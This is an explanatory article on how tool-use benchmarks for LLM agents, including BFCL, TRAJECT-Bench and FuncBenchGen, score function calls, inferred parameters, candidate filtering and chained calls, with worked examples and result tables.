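# How tool-use benchmarks for LLM agents test multi-step reasoning, candidate filtering and inferred tool parameters

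## Tool calls, parameters and how a simple benchmark scores them

A large language model (LLM) produces text, so it needs other software to look up today's weather, change a flight booking or read a company's database. Developers usually connect the model to that software through tool calling, also called function calling. A tool is a function that an ordinary program can run, and a tool call is the model's structured request to run a named function with given values. An agent is an LLM that works through a task by making tool calls, reading the results and deciding what to do next.

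Tool-use benchmarks are sets of tasks that measure how often an agent makes the right calls. In the easiest tasks, the user's request contains every value the call needs. Other benchmarks require the agent to work something out first, such as which of two instructions applies, which of forty hotels meets the user's conditions, or what date "the Friday after the conference" is. These harder benchmarks still work mostly the same way as the simple ones.

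### How a model calls a tool

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a setup for developers in which each tool is first given a schema, a machine-readable description that lists the tool's name, its parameters (the slots that a call fills with values), their types and which of them are required. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives the schema and later the result of the call, but it doesn't run the function or receive its code.

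The exchange runs as a loop. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide from the maker of ChatGPT, breaks it into five steps and uses a question about the weather in Paris as its example:

1. The application sends the model the user's question, together with the schema of a tool named `get_weather`.
2. The model replies with a tool call: `get_weather`, with Paris as the location.
3. The application runs the function and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius.
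4. The application sends the model the whole conversation so far, now with the call and its result.
5. The model answers the user, or makes another call, in which case the application goes back to step 3.

The full sequence of an agent's calls and the results it received in one task is its trajectory. In their survey of the field, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write a single call as

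Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

Running tool *d* with parameter values *u* while the environment is in state *s* returns feedback *f* and puts the environment in a new state *s*′. The model reads the feedback but may never see the state directly. For example, a tool that cancels a booking might return only "OK" while deleting a row from the database. A trajectory is a list of actions paired with their feedback, (*a*₀, *f*₀), (*a*₁, *f*₁) and so on, followed by a final answer *y*.

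### One schema and one call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, includes a tool that computes the area of a triangle. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, reproduce its schema. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "calculate_triangle_area",
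  "description": "Area of a triangle from base and height",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "base":   {"type": "integer"},
      "height": {"type": "integer"},
      "unit":   {"type": "string",
                 "description": "Unit of measure (default: 'units')"}
    },
    "required": ["base", "height"]
  }
}
```

If a user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5, a correct call is:

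```
{
  "name": "calculate_triangle_area",
  "arguments": {"base": 10, "height": 5}
}
```

The base and the height are required, and a call that lacks either one is invalid. The unit is optional, and if the model leaves it out, the function uses the default, the word "units". That default appears only in the description, so a model has to read the description to know what happens when it omits the unit. If the user had given the lengths in centimetres, a call without a unit would still be valid, but the answer would have the wrong label.

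Developers can enforce the form of a call. OpenAI offers a "strict mode" that makes calls follow the schema reliably. An application built on Claude can also answer an incomplete call with an error message that names the missing parameter. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude then retries with the parameter filled in, two or three times if necessary, before apologising to the user. But a well-formed call can still be wrong, since the schema above allows a base of 100 as well as a base of 10.

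Malformed calls are fairly rare. Ye and colleagues ran eight small open models on BFCL's single-request tasks to test whether a model's confidence predicts the correctness of its calls. On average, 3.4% of the outputs failed to parse as a call. The rest could be checked for the right function and values.

### The parts of a benchmark task

A benchmark task has a request, a set of tools, an environment where the calls run, a reference call (the call recorded as correct) and a scoring rule. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a port of part of the BFCL benchmark to a public testing framework, gives one complete task record. The user has a loaded die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only tool is `calc_binomial_probability`, which requires the number of trials *n*, the number of successes *k* and the probability of success *p*. The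 reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

The environment here is little more than the function itself. In an airline booking task, it would include a database that the agent's calls can read and change. The scoring rule in the die record requires the value returned by running the call to match the expected value exactly.

For most of BFCL's single-request tasks, the scoring program doesn't run the model's function calls. Running every call would mean keeping thousands of functions in working order, so *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a check on the call's structure. A program parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the kind of diagram a compiler builds from source code. The function's name is at the top, and each parameter has a branch with its value. The program then compares the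 tree with the reference. *APIGen* (2024), which used an early version of the benchmark, lists function names, required parameters and data types among the things the benchmark checks. The values must also match. Extra spaces or a different order of parameters make no difference, since they disappear in the tree.

This kind of scoring is cheap, and the same output always gets the same score. It needs no second LLM as a judge. For that reason, *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of the data formats that agents read and write, rates BFCL as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses.

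A strict comparison with one reference would still reject some correct calls to the triangle tool, because omitting the unit has the same effect as stating the default. BFCL's reference answers can therefore list several accepted values for one parameter, as *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes.

The tasks differ in how many tools the model sees and how many calls it has to make. In the table below, the task counts come from Ye and colleagues, and the scores come from *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026). That paper studies models that pass each word through the same layers several times, and it uses Qwen3-8B, a small open model without this looping, as a baseline.

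| Category | Tools supplied | Calls required | Tasks | Qwen3-8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one | one | 400 | 95.5% |
| Multiple | two to four | one | 200 | 96.0% |
| Parallel | one | several | 200 | 91.5% |
| Parallel-Multiple | several | several | 200 | 89.5% |

In one Parallel task, the user wants Spotify to play Taylor Swift for 20 minutes and Maroon 5 for 15. The model has to make two calls and attach each duration to the right artist. BFCL also has an Irrelevance category, in which the supplied tool cannot do what the user wants, so the model should make no call.

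When a small model already scores about 90% or more in every row, the table leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

### How the leaderboard grew

In 2022, the Berkeley group could find no open model that called functions reliably without worked examples, so it trained its own. It then had no good way to measure how well such models worked, so it built BFCL. Salesforce, which later worked with the group on a version of BFCL for spoken requests, tells this history in a post about that project.

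The project's software page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists what each version added. Version 1 introduced the structural check, and version 2 added functions and requests contributed by companies and hobbyists. Version 3 added conversations with several turns. Version 4 added web search, memory and a test of how sensitive models are to format changes. The current version has 22 sets of tasks, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark.

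The multi-turn tasks are designed differently. In each turn, the user asks for something, and the agent makes one or more calls and then replies in words. Each turn starts from the state the previous one left, so a fixed list of calls is a poor way to score these tasks. *LEAP* (2026), which uses the conversations to test a method for predicting an agent's next action, reports that the official program judges the final state and the responses. There are four multi-turn categories with 200 conversations each. One is the base set, and the others have a missing function, a missing parameter or a very long context.

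Official scores on these conversations are noisy. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) compared pairs of runs by the same open model under conditions that turned out to make no difference. Depending on the model, the verdict changed on between 22 and 147 of the 800 conversations. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total, but a gap of a point or two between models may still be noise. The verdicts are also open to dispute. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed 200 tasks from version 4 disagreed with the official label on 40 of them.

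Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models did very well on single requests, but that memory, long-horizon reasoning and decisions that depend on how a task unfolds remained open problems. In their plain-language summary, they add that models struggled when they had to decide *not* to act. These findings are about models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

### What the simple design leaves out

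The request contains every value the loaded-die call needs: 20 rolls, five sixes and 60%. The model has to match each number to its parameter and convert 60% to 0.6. This takes some understanding of language, and a model that assigned 5 to *n* would fail, but the model doesn't have to look anything up or compare options. Popescu and colleagues call the main challenge of the Simple category "argument grounding", which in practice mostly means putting stated values into the right parameters.

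Some BFCL tasks go a little beyond this. Popescu and colleagues' examples include a request about a *fair* die, where the model has to know that *p* is 1/6. In another, the user wants the weather in Ottawa but the tool accepts only coordinates, so the model has to supply the city's latitude and longitude from memory. Both are inferred parameters, meaning that the user never states the value and the model must derive it from something else. BFCL's categories mix inferred parameters with plain copying, so a Multiple or Parallel-Multiple score doesn't show how well a model handles the inferred ones.

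The lack of an environment is a larger gap. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), which compares tool calls in the usual JSON format with calls written as program code, used BFCL v4 tasks whose functions return their own arguments. The results therefore can't give the agent new information or change what it should do next. The paper lists this as a limitation and describes what it measures as "argument serialization accuracy". It also states that its results may not transfer to settings where a returned value affects a later call.

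Copying values may also be what a well-built application least needs from a model. OpenAI's guide advises developers not to make the model fill in values they already know. If the program has the order number, for example, it should pass the number in code and drop that parameter from the schema. The more closely developers follow this advice, the larger the share of remaining parameters whose values the model has to work out.

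Qwen3-8B gets 95.5% on Simple tasks but had a success rate of only 34.5% on NESTful, a benchmark in which later calls use the outputs of earlier ones. On NESTful, it scored 0.979 out of 1 for choosing the right functions and 0.774 for the parameters. The dependence between calls may not explain the whole drop, because NESTful also uses different tools and scores models by running their calls.

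## What makes a task require reasoning before a tool call

A task requires reasoning before a tool call if an agent can't make a correct call just by copying values from the request into the schema. A request to book "the cheapest room that takes dogs" requires reasoning because the booking tool takes a room number, which the user hasn't given. The loaded-die task doesn't require it, since the user states all three numbers.

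In a task with several calls, the test applies to each call when the agent has to make it. If an instruction is conditional, a call copied from the request can be right by luck. Suppose a user writes, "If it rains in Lisbon tomorrow, text Ana 'Bring an umbrella'." The recipient and the message are in the request, so an agent that always sends the text without checking the forecast will be right whenever it rains. To rule out such luck, the copied call has to be correct in every situation the request leaves open.

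Let Copy(*r*) be the set of calls an agent can build by copying from request *r*, plus the option of making no call. Let *C*(*s*) be the set of correct choices in environment state *s*. The task requires reasoning if no single member of Copy(*r*) belongs to *C*(*s*) for every state *s* that the request leaves open. Sending Ana the text is correct in the rainy state and making no call is correct in the dry one. Neither choice is correct in both, so the agent has to use the forecast.

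### One request, worked in full

> I speak at the Lisbon conference on 14 May. Book the cheapest hotel within 1 km of the venue, with breakfast, for the night before. If the venue is over 10 km from the airport, book a taxi too.

Suppose the agent has looked up the venue and searched for hotels, and the search returned three:

| Hotel | Price | Distance from venue | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €140 | 0.6 km | yes |
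| B | €120 | 0.9 km | no |
| C | €110 | 1.8 km | yes |

A map tool has also returned a distance of 12 km between the venue and the airport. If the user wrote in December 2026, the right bookings are:

```
book_hotel(hotel="A", check_in="2027-05-13", check_out="2027-05-14")
book_taxi(pickup="Lisbon Airport", destination="Hotel A", date="2027-05-13")
```

The user never mentions hotel A or 13 May. The only date in the request is the day of the talk, which is also the check-out date, but the agent has to work that out. Getting from the request to these calls takes four steps:

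1. Inferred dates: the night before a talk on 14 May means checking in on 13 May and leaving on 14 May. The year is missing too, so the agent has to take the next 14 May after today.
2. Filter: the hotel must be within 1 km and serve breakfast. These are hard constraints, which a hotel must meet to be acceptable at all. B fails on breakfast and C on distance.
3. Minimum: of the hotels that are left, the agent takes the cheapest.
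4. Branch: 12 km is more than 10 km, so the agent books the taxi.

An agent that leaves out one of these steps makes a specific mistake:

| What the agent leaves out | Resulting call | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the dates | hotel A, 14 to 15 May | No room on the night before the talk |
| Checking breakfast | hotel B, 13 to 14 May | €20 cheaper, but no breakfast |
| Checking distance | hotel C, 13 to 14 May | 1.8 km from the venue |
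| Comparing prices | hotel A, 13 to 14 May | None, because only A qualifies |
| Checking the airport distance | no taxi call | No ride from the airport |

Each of the wrong hotel bookings is a value error, meaning a call to the right tool with a wrong parameter value. These calls are valid under the schema, and the booking system will accept them without an error message, so the agent gets no indication that it should try again.

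This example doesn't test the price comparison, because the filter leaves a single hotel and an agent that ignored prices after filtering would still book the right one. To test it, the list needs a second qualifying hotel, such as D at €155, 0.4 km away and with breakfast. An agent that took the nearest suitable hotel would then book D and overpay by €15. The order of the steps also matters. An agent that looks for the cheapest hotel first gets C, and if it then checks only C against the conditions, it may tell the user that nothing suitable exists.

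The branch has a similar weakness, because an agent that always books a taxi gets this task right without checking the map. A benchmark can detect this by adding a matching task in which the venue is 8 km from the airport and a taxi is the wrong choice.

How much reasoning a request needs also depends on the tools' schemas. If the hotel search had parameters for maximum distance and breakfast, and could sort by price, the agent could copy "1 km" and "breakfast" into the search and book the first result. The search tool would then filter the hotels and find the cheapest one.

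### What else makes a task hard

A task can need many calls and still only require the agent to copy values from the request. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai et al., 2026) gives an example with three calls to shopping tools. The user wants Wayfair's search suggestions for "red office chair", Asos's suggestions for "bikini top" and a list of Asos's categories, and states the store, country, currency and language code for the Asos calls. An agent could lose track of one of these details, but it doesn't have to infer any of them. By contrast, the request about a *fair* die in BFCL needs only one call, but the agent must infer the probability.

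Choosing among many tools is a separate difficulty from choosing among candidates such as hotels, though both can involve "filtering". *ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested what happens when software filters the menu of tools before the agent sees it. The agents worked on calendar, email, file and contact tasks, with libraries of 25, 100 or 250 tools. Many of these tools were distractors, such as near-duplicates of the right tool, tools that take the same arguments but do something else, and tools that belong later in the task.

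Seven models completed an average of 32.1% of the tasks when every tool was visible and 85.7% when a filter showed only the tool needed next. Showing fewer tools wasn't enough, since a filter that picked the five tools with the best keyword match reached only 22.1%. The successful filter used a record of what each tool requires and what it changes. It left an average of 0.99 tools visible per step, so the software made nearly all of the choice between tools for the model.

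That kind of filtering removes functions before a call. In the Lisbon task, the agent filters candidates, which are the options a tool has returned. Even if a perfect tool filter showed only `book_hotel`, the agent would still have to choose between A, B and C.

Long or nested values are a third source of difficulty. A flight booking might need an object for each passenger, with a name, date of birth and passport number that the user has already typed out. A model can drop a digit or put a field in the wrong place, but it doesn't have to derive anything. The tasks in some benchmarks, such as ComplexFuncBench, include both long values and inferred ones.

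Memorised facts are harder to separate from reasoning. In BFCL's Ottawa weather task, copying fails, but a model can recall the city's coordinates without any reasoning. If it doesn't remember them, it will fail however well it reasons. A benchmark can avoid this by letting the agent look the fact up, or by using data that no model could have memorised, such as made-up hotel prices. Memory can also mislead a model. The real Lisbon airport is only about 7 km from the city centre, so a model that relied on memory instead of checking the distance to this venue could decide that no taxi was necessary.

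### Hard cases for the definition

An agent can copy the word "tomorrow" into a tool call if the tool accepts it, but if the tool requires a date in digits, the agent has to find out today's date and add a day. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024), an Apple benchmark with 1,032 test scenarios, calls turning an everyday expression into the form a tool accepts "canonicalization". One of its examples turns "this Friday" into 5/24/2024, which requires knowing the current date.

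Some tasks are deliberately impossible because a necessary tool is missing. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no way to get it. GPT-4 made up a timestamp, passed it to a tool that calculates time differences, and scored zero. So when a request includes the word "tomorrow" and the agent has neither a clock nor a user who can tell it the date, the correct response may be to make no tool call.

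**Converting units.** A workable test is to count a conversion as copying, rather than reasoning, if it rewrites the same quantity by a fixed rule. Changing a user's "1 km" to 1000 for a tool that takes metres is copying, and so is changing 60% to 0.6. Converting euros to dollars requires reasoning because it needs the current exchange rate. Getting from "the night before 14 May" to 13 May also requires reasoning, because the result is a different date. A stricter test, under which any value missing from the request requires reasoning, would include even writing "$" as USD, and hardly any task would count as copying. Lu and colleagues place such conversions in the same category as dates, but note that a model can do some of them alone and needs a tool for others.

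Suppose a search returns one hotel with the ID 7731, and the booking tool takes a hotel ID. The ID isn't in the request, so the task satisfies the definition as worded, but the agent only has to realise that the search comes first and then copy the ID from its result. A dependency graph (a diagram of which calls use which outputs) records this kind of link. If the search returns three hotels, the agent has to choose one before it copies the ID, and a wrong choice gives a wrong call. It makes sense to count an ID as copied when the earlier result contains only one value that fits the parameter.

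A benchmark has to check everything an agent does in a task, including calls the task didn't require. Suppose the task is to book a taxi and the one suitable hotel out of three in Lisbon. An agent that books the taxi and all three hotels has made both correct calls, so a score that counts only required calls would give it full marks. Comparing the booking database with its intended state would reveal the two extra reservations. Unnecessary lookups are less serious because they waste time and money but change nothing.

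Models make some needless tool calls even though they have the information to avoid them. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark of 2,700 tasks that differ in whether the model needs a tool. A linear classifier could predict from the model's internal activations whether it needed a tool, before the model had written anything. Using this signal to steer the model reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

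### The same calls behind a clear and an indirect wording

One way to measure reasoning is to keep the correct calls fixed and change only the request. TRAJECT-Bench does this with 2,000 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair have the same reference trajectory, but the "simple" one names the tools' functions and the main values, while the "hard" one only hints at them. For example, "sort hotels by review score" becomes "hotels with good record". The benchmark has 1,228 tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, in ten domains including travel, finance and music. It also has 1,870 sequential requests, each with only one wording, in which later calls use earlier results. The paper gives a total of 5,670 requests, but its counts by domain add up to 5,870.

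An LLM created each pair of request and tool calls by writing the calls first. It was given a type of task, such as finding accommodation, and the tools for that domain, and wrote a set of calls with all their values filled in. The sets usually have three to ten calls, sometimes more, and no call depends on another. An LLM then wrote several versions of each request, and an automatic process picked those that best matched the calls. Human inspectors checked that the request stated or implied every tool and parameter value. According to He and colleagues, only a very small fraction needed changes.

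In the main test, a model sees the request and all tools from the relevant domain, and writes out its full list of calls at once. Three of the scores compare this list with the reference:

- Exact match is the share of requests for which the model picked exactly the right set of tools. Despite its name, it ignores the parameter values.
- Inclusion is the share of the required tools that the model picked. Extra tools don't lower it.
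- Usage measures the parameters. A call counts as correct only if all its values match the reference, after a program has evened out differences in date format, capital letters and spacing.

An LLM judge also rates how well the calls would satisfy the request and checks the final answer against the reference answer. The ten models are all from 2025, so the size of the gaps between scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

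| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Inclusion, hard | Usage, simple | Usage, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 0.846 | 0.445 | 0.668 | 0.839 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.851 | 0.442 | 0.652 | 0.835 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.844 | 0.440 | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.796 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.833 | 0.439 | 0.669 | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| o4-mini | 0.823 | 0.376 | 0.629 | 0.824 | 0.726 |
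| Kimi K2 | 0.815 | 0.321 | 0.666 | 0.872 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.714 | 0.216 | 0.538 | 0.784 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.652 | 0.174 | 0.559 | 0.715 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.817 | 0.155 | 0.589 | 0.819 | 0.626 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.603 |

Every model gets much worse at picking the tools when the wording is hard. The drop in exact match ranges from 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.66 for GPT-5 mini. o4-mini and GPT-5 mini score almost the same on the simple wordings but far apart on the hard ones, so a good score on the former is a poor predictor of the score on the latter.

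Parameter scores fall much less. Usage drops by 0.05 for Claude 4 and 0.01 for Qwen3-235B, though by 0.19 for GPT-5 mini. Usage apparently covers only the calls a model made, because on the hard wordings it is higher than Inclusion for all ten models. If it covered every required call, missing calls would count as wrong and Usage couldn't exceed Inclusion. When the better models found the right tool, they filled in its parameters correctly almost as often as before, though the tools they still found may have been the ones with easier parameters. So the hard wordings mostly test whether a model can tell which functions a vague request calls for, and to a smaller extent whether it can infer parameter values.

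He and colleagues sort the failures into four types, without counting how often each occurs:

- Models confuse similar tools. One model fetched Airbnb's list of amenities when the user wanted the codes for hotel amenities.
- Models choose a tool by its description and overlook its parameters. For airports in France, one model picked a tool that lists all airports and can't take a country.
- Models make redundant calls, such as a search for railway stations when the user only wanted hotels and airports.
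- Models miss what an indirect request implies. One user wanted somewhere "that past guests have loved", and the model never set the hotel search to sort by reviews.

The last example fits the definition well, because the value `REVIEW` isn't in the request and the agent can infer it. Some of the other failures may be due to ambiguous requests. One user asked for "a quick read on recent air pollution". The reference call fetches historical data, but the model fetched current data, which many people would also consider a reasonable reading.

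### Does the pairing isolate reasoning?

Within each pair, the number of calls, the available tools and the length of the values are the same, so none of them can explain the drop in exact match. These controls matter because exact match also falls as the number of tools in a trajectory grows, most steeply between three and five.

But the hard wordings are also less clear, as one published pair shows. In the simple version, the user wants hotel reviews from Priceline, the languages that Booking.com supports and a list of cities for comparing living costs. In the hard version, Priceline becomes "a major U.S. hotel aggregator" and Booking.com becomes "the leading global booking portal". The travel tools also include Hotels.com, which fits the first description too, so reasoning can't establish that the user meant Priceline. In the hard version, the user also asks for things that none of the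 reference calls covers, such as a summary of pros and cons for central hotels. Recognising a company from a description takes general knowledge, so the hard version also tests memory.

In the same pair, the reference call for both versions looks up reviews of hotel 700022612, in English and French, from verified guests only. Neither request contains the hotel's ID or anything from which an agent could derive it, even though the inspectors were supposed to check for this. When the benchmark's builders ran the reference call, it returned an error indicating that it had found no reviews.

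The sequential requests can have the opposite fault of giving the agent a value it is supposed to look up. In the published example, the user asks for the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song and includes its track number, 301161123. The agent is supposed to search for the song and then fetch its details, which include that number, but it could skip both steps and copy the number from the request into the final call.

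Some evidence suggests that wording alone accounts for part of the drop. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues used a retriever, a program that selects the 20 tools whose descriptions are most similar to the request, without reasoning about what the user needs. When searching only tools from the same domain, one such program found 91% of the required tools for the simple wordings and 59% for the hard ones. The hard requests therefore share much less vocabulary with the descriptions of the tools they require. Models can handle this difference better than a retriever can, but it has nothing to do with dates, filters or conditions.

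Giving models more opportunity to think didn't help much either. A prompt to reason step by step lowered Claude 4's exact-match score on hard wordings slightly, from 0.445 to 0.438, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.442 to 0.393. He et al. point out that most of the models were already reasoning before they answered, which may fully explain why the prompt didn't help. Running the calls one at a time, so that Claude 4 could read each result before continuing, raised its score only to 0.463. We would expect both results if some of the hard requests lacked the information needed to identify the reference calls, but the results don't prove that.

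The comparison would be cleaner if both wordings were equally clear. The plain version of the Lisbon request could be "Book hotel A from 13 to 14 May 2027, and a taxi from Lisbon Airport to the hotel on 13 May." It calls for the same bookings as the original, and a careful human would get both versions right. If the agent received the hotel list and the airport distance in both versions, the original wouldn't require extra searches. If the agent then handled the plain version but failed the original, it would have made a mistake with the dates, the filter, the minimum or the branch, and its booking would usually show which.

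## Chains in which each call needs an earlier result

In the Lisbon example, the agent already had the hotel list and the distance to the airport. If it has to fetch them itself, the calls form a chain: the hotel search needs the venue's location, and the booking needs a hotel from the search. A dependency graph shows these links. An arrow from one call to another means that the second call uses the first one's output:

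```
1 find_venue ──┬──> 2 search_hotels ──┬──> 4 book_hotel
               │                      │
               │                      └──> 5 book_taxi
               │
               └──> 3 get_distance
```

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* writes such a graph as *G* = (*C*, *E*), where *C* is the set of required calls and *E* contains the arrow (*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) whenever the output of *c*ᵢ fills a parameter of *c*ⱼ. An order of calls respects the graph if every arrow runs from an earlier call to a later one. The orders 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 both do. The agent can also make calls 2 and 3 at the same time, since neither uses the other's result. The graph can't contain a loop, because a call in the loop would need its own result. Papers therefore call it a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

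There is no arrow from 3 to 5 because the distance determines whether the agent should book a taxi but isn't a value in the taxi call. Conditional branches like this one need separate treatment.

### What makes a chain hard

Depth is the number of arrows on the longest path, which is two in the graph above. To find the first call in a deep chain, an agent has to work backwards from the goal through several missing values. An early mistake also affects everything that depends on it.

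Distracting functions make the right sequence of calls harder to find. If the agent also had a `find_restaurants` tool that took a location, it would accept the venue's coordinates just as the hotel search does. The agent would have to recognise that searching for restaurants doesn't help with the task.

The agent also has to keep track of the values it has obtained. By the time it books the taxi, the conversation may contain coordinates, several hotel IDs, prices and a distance. It has to pick the right value and notice if the one it needs isn't there yet.

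### How errors compound

If each call is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one wrong call makes the task fail, then the chance of completing a task with *N* calls is *p*^*N*. At 95% accuracy per call, this is about 60% for ten calls and 36% for twenty.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around. Setting *p*^*H* equal to a success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the length of task at which a model's success falls to *s*:

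*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of one half, *H* is about 14 calls at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A small gain on a single-call benchmark can therefore make much longer chains feasible.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects an error. In practice, errors can make further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse even very large models did at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

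*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern from Toolathlon, a benchmark for tool-using agents. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate from the usual path if the previous call had deviated. The deviations were not randomly assigned, so hard tasks may explain part of the association.

If each call succeeds with probability *p* and the agent never corrects a mistake, a chain of *N* calls succeeds with probability *p*^*N*. Long runs can fail faster than this only if the error rate rises during the run. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, instead argues that long runs fail faster because agents rarely detect and undo early mistakes, but *p*^*N* is already the success rate for agents that never do so.

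Chains can also do much better than the formula. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, joined up to 20 subtasks into one workflow and also tested each subtask alone. For 19 models, the success rates on single subtasks predicted that 41.4% of runs on the 20-subtask workflows would succeed, but 74.4% did. (Both figures leave out two families of workflows with many versions that no model passed.)

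Part of this gap arises because the grading checks only the last subtask and the earlier ones that matter for it. Successful runs were also shorter than a chain of 20 independent steps, with a median of 14 calls, or fewer than one per subtask. Wan and colleagues also think successes cluster, because a model that handles the start of a workflow tends to handle the rest. In an extreme case, a model that got every call right in 95% of tasks and every call wrong in the others would have 95% accuracy per call and would complete 95% of chains of any length.

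### FuncBenchGen

To find out which features of a chain cause failures, a benchmark has to vary them one at a time. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, built FuncBenchGen for this purpose. It is a program that creates a new set of functions for each task at test time:

1. It creates a path of required functions with the chosen depth, ending at the function that produces the answer.
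2. It adds required functions that feed into existing ones until it reaches the chosen number, without exceeding the depth. It also adds some random arrows between them.
3. It adds distractors. A connected distractor accepts the output of a required function, but the task never needs its result. A disconnected distractor shares no variables with the required functions.
4. It gives the functions random names and the variables random three-digit values, and writes a schema for each function.

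The agent sees the schemas but not the graph. In one example, the prompt states that the variable `mfmjsy` is 731 and asks for the value of `bujxye`. The tool `func_yep` turns a variable of "type_uxe with subtype_muw" into one of "type_beo with subtype_dej". To use the result, the agent must find a function that takes the same type and subtype. Many variables can share a type, but each has its own subtype. Maekawa and colleagues chose this system because matching variable names made the tasks too easy.

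A function returns the right number only if all its inputs are exactly right. Otherwise it returns a random number without an error message, so an agent can use a wrong result in later calls without detecting the error.

The answers can't be in a model's training data or on a web page, because they don't exist until the test begins. General knowledge about hotels or geometry doesn't help either. But the generator's code is public, so developers could still train a model on other tasks from it.

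The main experiment used 5, 10 or 20 required functions and up to 40 distractors, though one table caption gives the maximum number of distractors as 20. The distractors were all connected, all disconnected or half of each. Each combination of settings had five graphs, and an agent could make at most twice the necessary number of calls. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model found the right value, with its score on graphs without distractors in brackets.

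| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5 (80.0) | 38.2 (28.9) | 15.0 (14.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5 (65.0) | 14.4 (20.0) | 6.0 (10.0) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5 (35.0) | 13.8 (22.2) | 7.2 (10.0) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 (20.0) | 7.6 (8.9) | 4.2 (4.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 (15.0) | 2.2 (6.7) | 0.2 (2.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 (10.0) | 8.2 (4.4) | 3.8 (4.0) |
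| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0 (10.0) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. If GPT-5's accuracy per call had stayed at the level implied by its score on tasks with five functions, it would have solved about 53% of the tasks with ten functions and 28% of those with twenty. It did considerably worse, probably in part because the larger graphs were also deeper.

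Depth has a large effect even when the number of calls is fixed. With ten required functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of the tasks at depth 1 but fewer than 30% at depths between 4 and 8. The formula *p*^*N* can't explain this difference if *p* is the same for all calls, since *N* is ten in both cases. At depth 1, nine functions feed directly into the last one and need only values stated in the prompt, so most of the work is copying. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 recovered slightly on the deepest graphs, which are close to a single path and have few branches to keep track of.

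For most models, connected distractors lowered scores the most. Mixing connected and disconnected distractors often gave results in between. Disconnected distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but seemed to raise GPT-5's, and Maekawa and colleagues suggest that they may have led GPT-5 to consider its calls more carefully. The apparent increase could also be chance, because the scores without distractors come from only 20 to 50 tasks per graph size.

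GPT-5 also needed time to reason. At its lowest reasoning setting, it solved more than half of the tasks on graphs with five functions when there were no distractors, but fewer than 20% in all other conditions.

### The errors and the attempted repair

The test program checked every call and sorted the errors into four types. Models almost never called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of inputs. Using a variable before the agent had obtained its value accounted for 67% to 81% of each model's errors. Nearly all the others, 18% to 33%, were wrong values for variables the agent had already obtained.

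These percentages are based on calls, not failed tasks. An agent that keeps calling functions after a mistake can add many errors to the total, so the most common error isn't necessarily the one that caused the most failures.

In one failure, GPT-5 never called two of the required functions and then called the final function with unrelated values. In another, it obtained the right value in its fifth call but used the output of a distractor instead in its ninth.

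To address this problem, Maekawa and colleagues made every function return a list of all the values obtained so far, along with its usual output. The list contained no new information, and it included any wrong values the agent had produced. On 80 tasks whose graphs had five required functions, this raised GPT-5's successes from 50 (62.5%) to 65 (81.3%), halving its failures. Most of the other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 changed little or got slightly worse.

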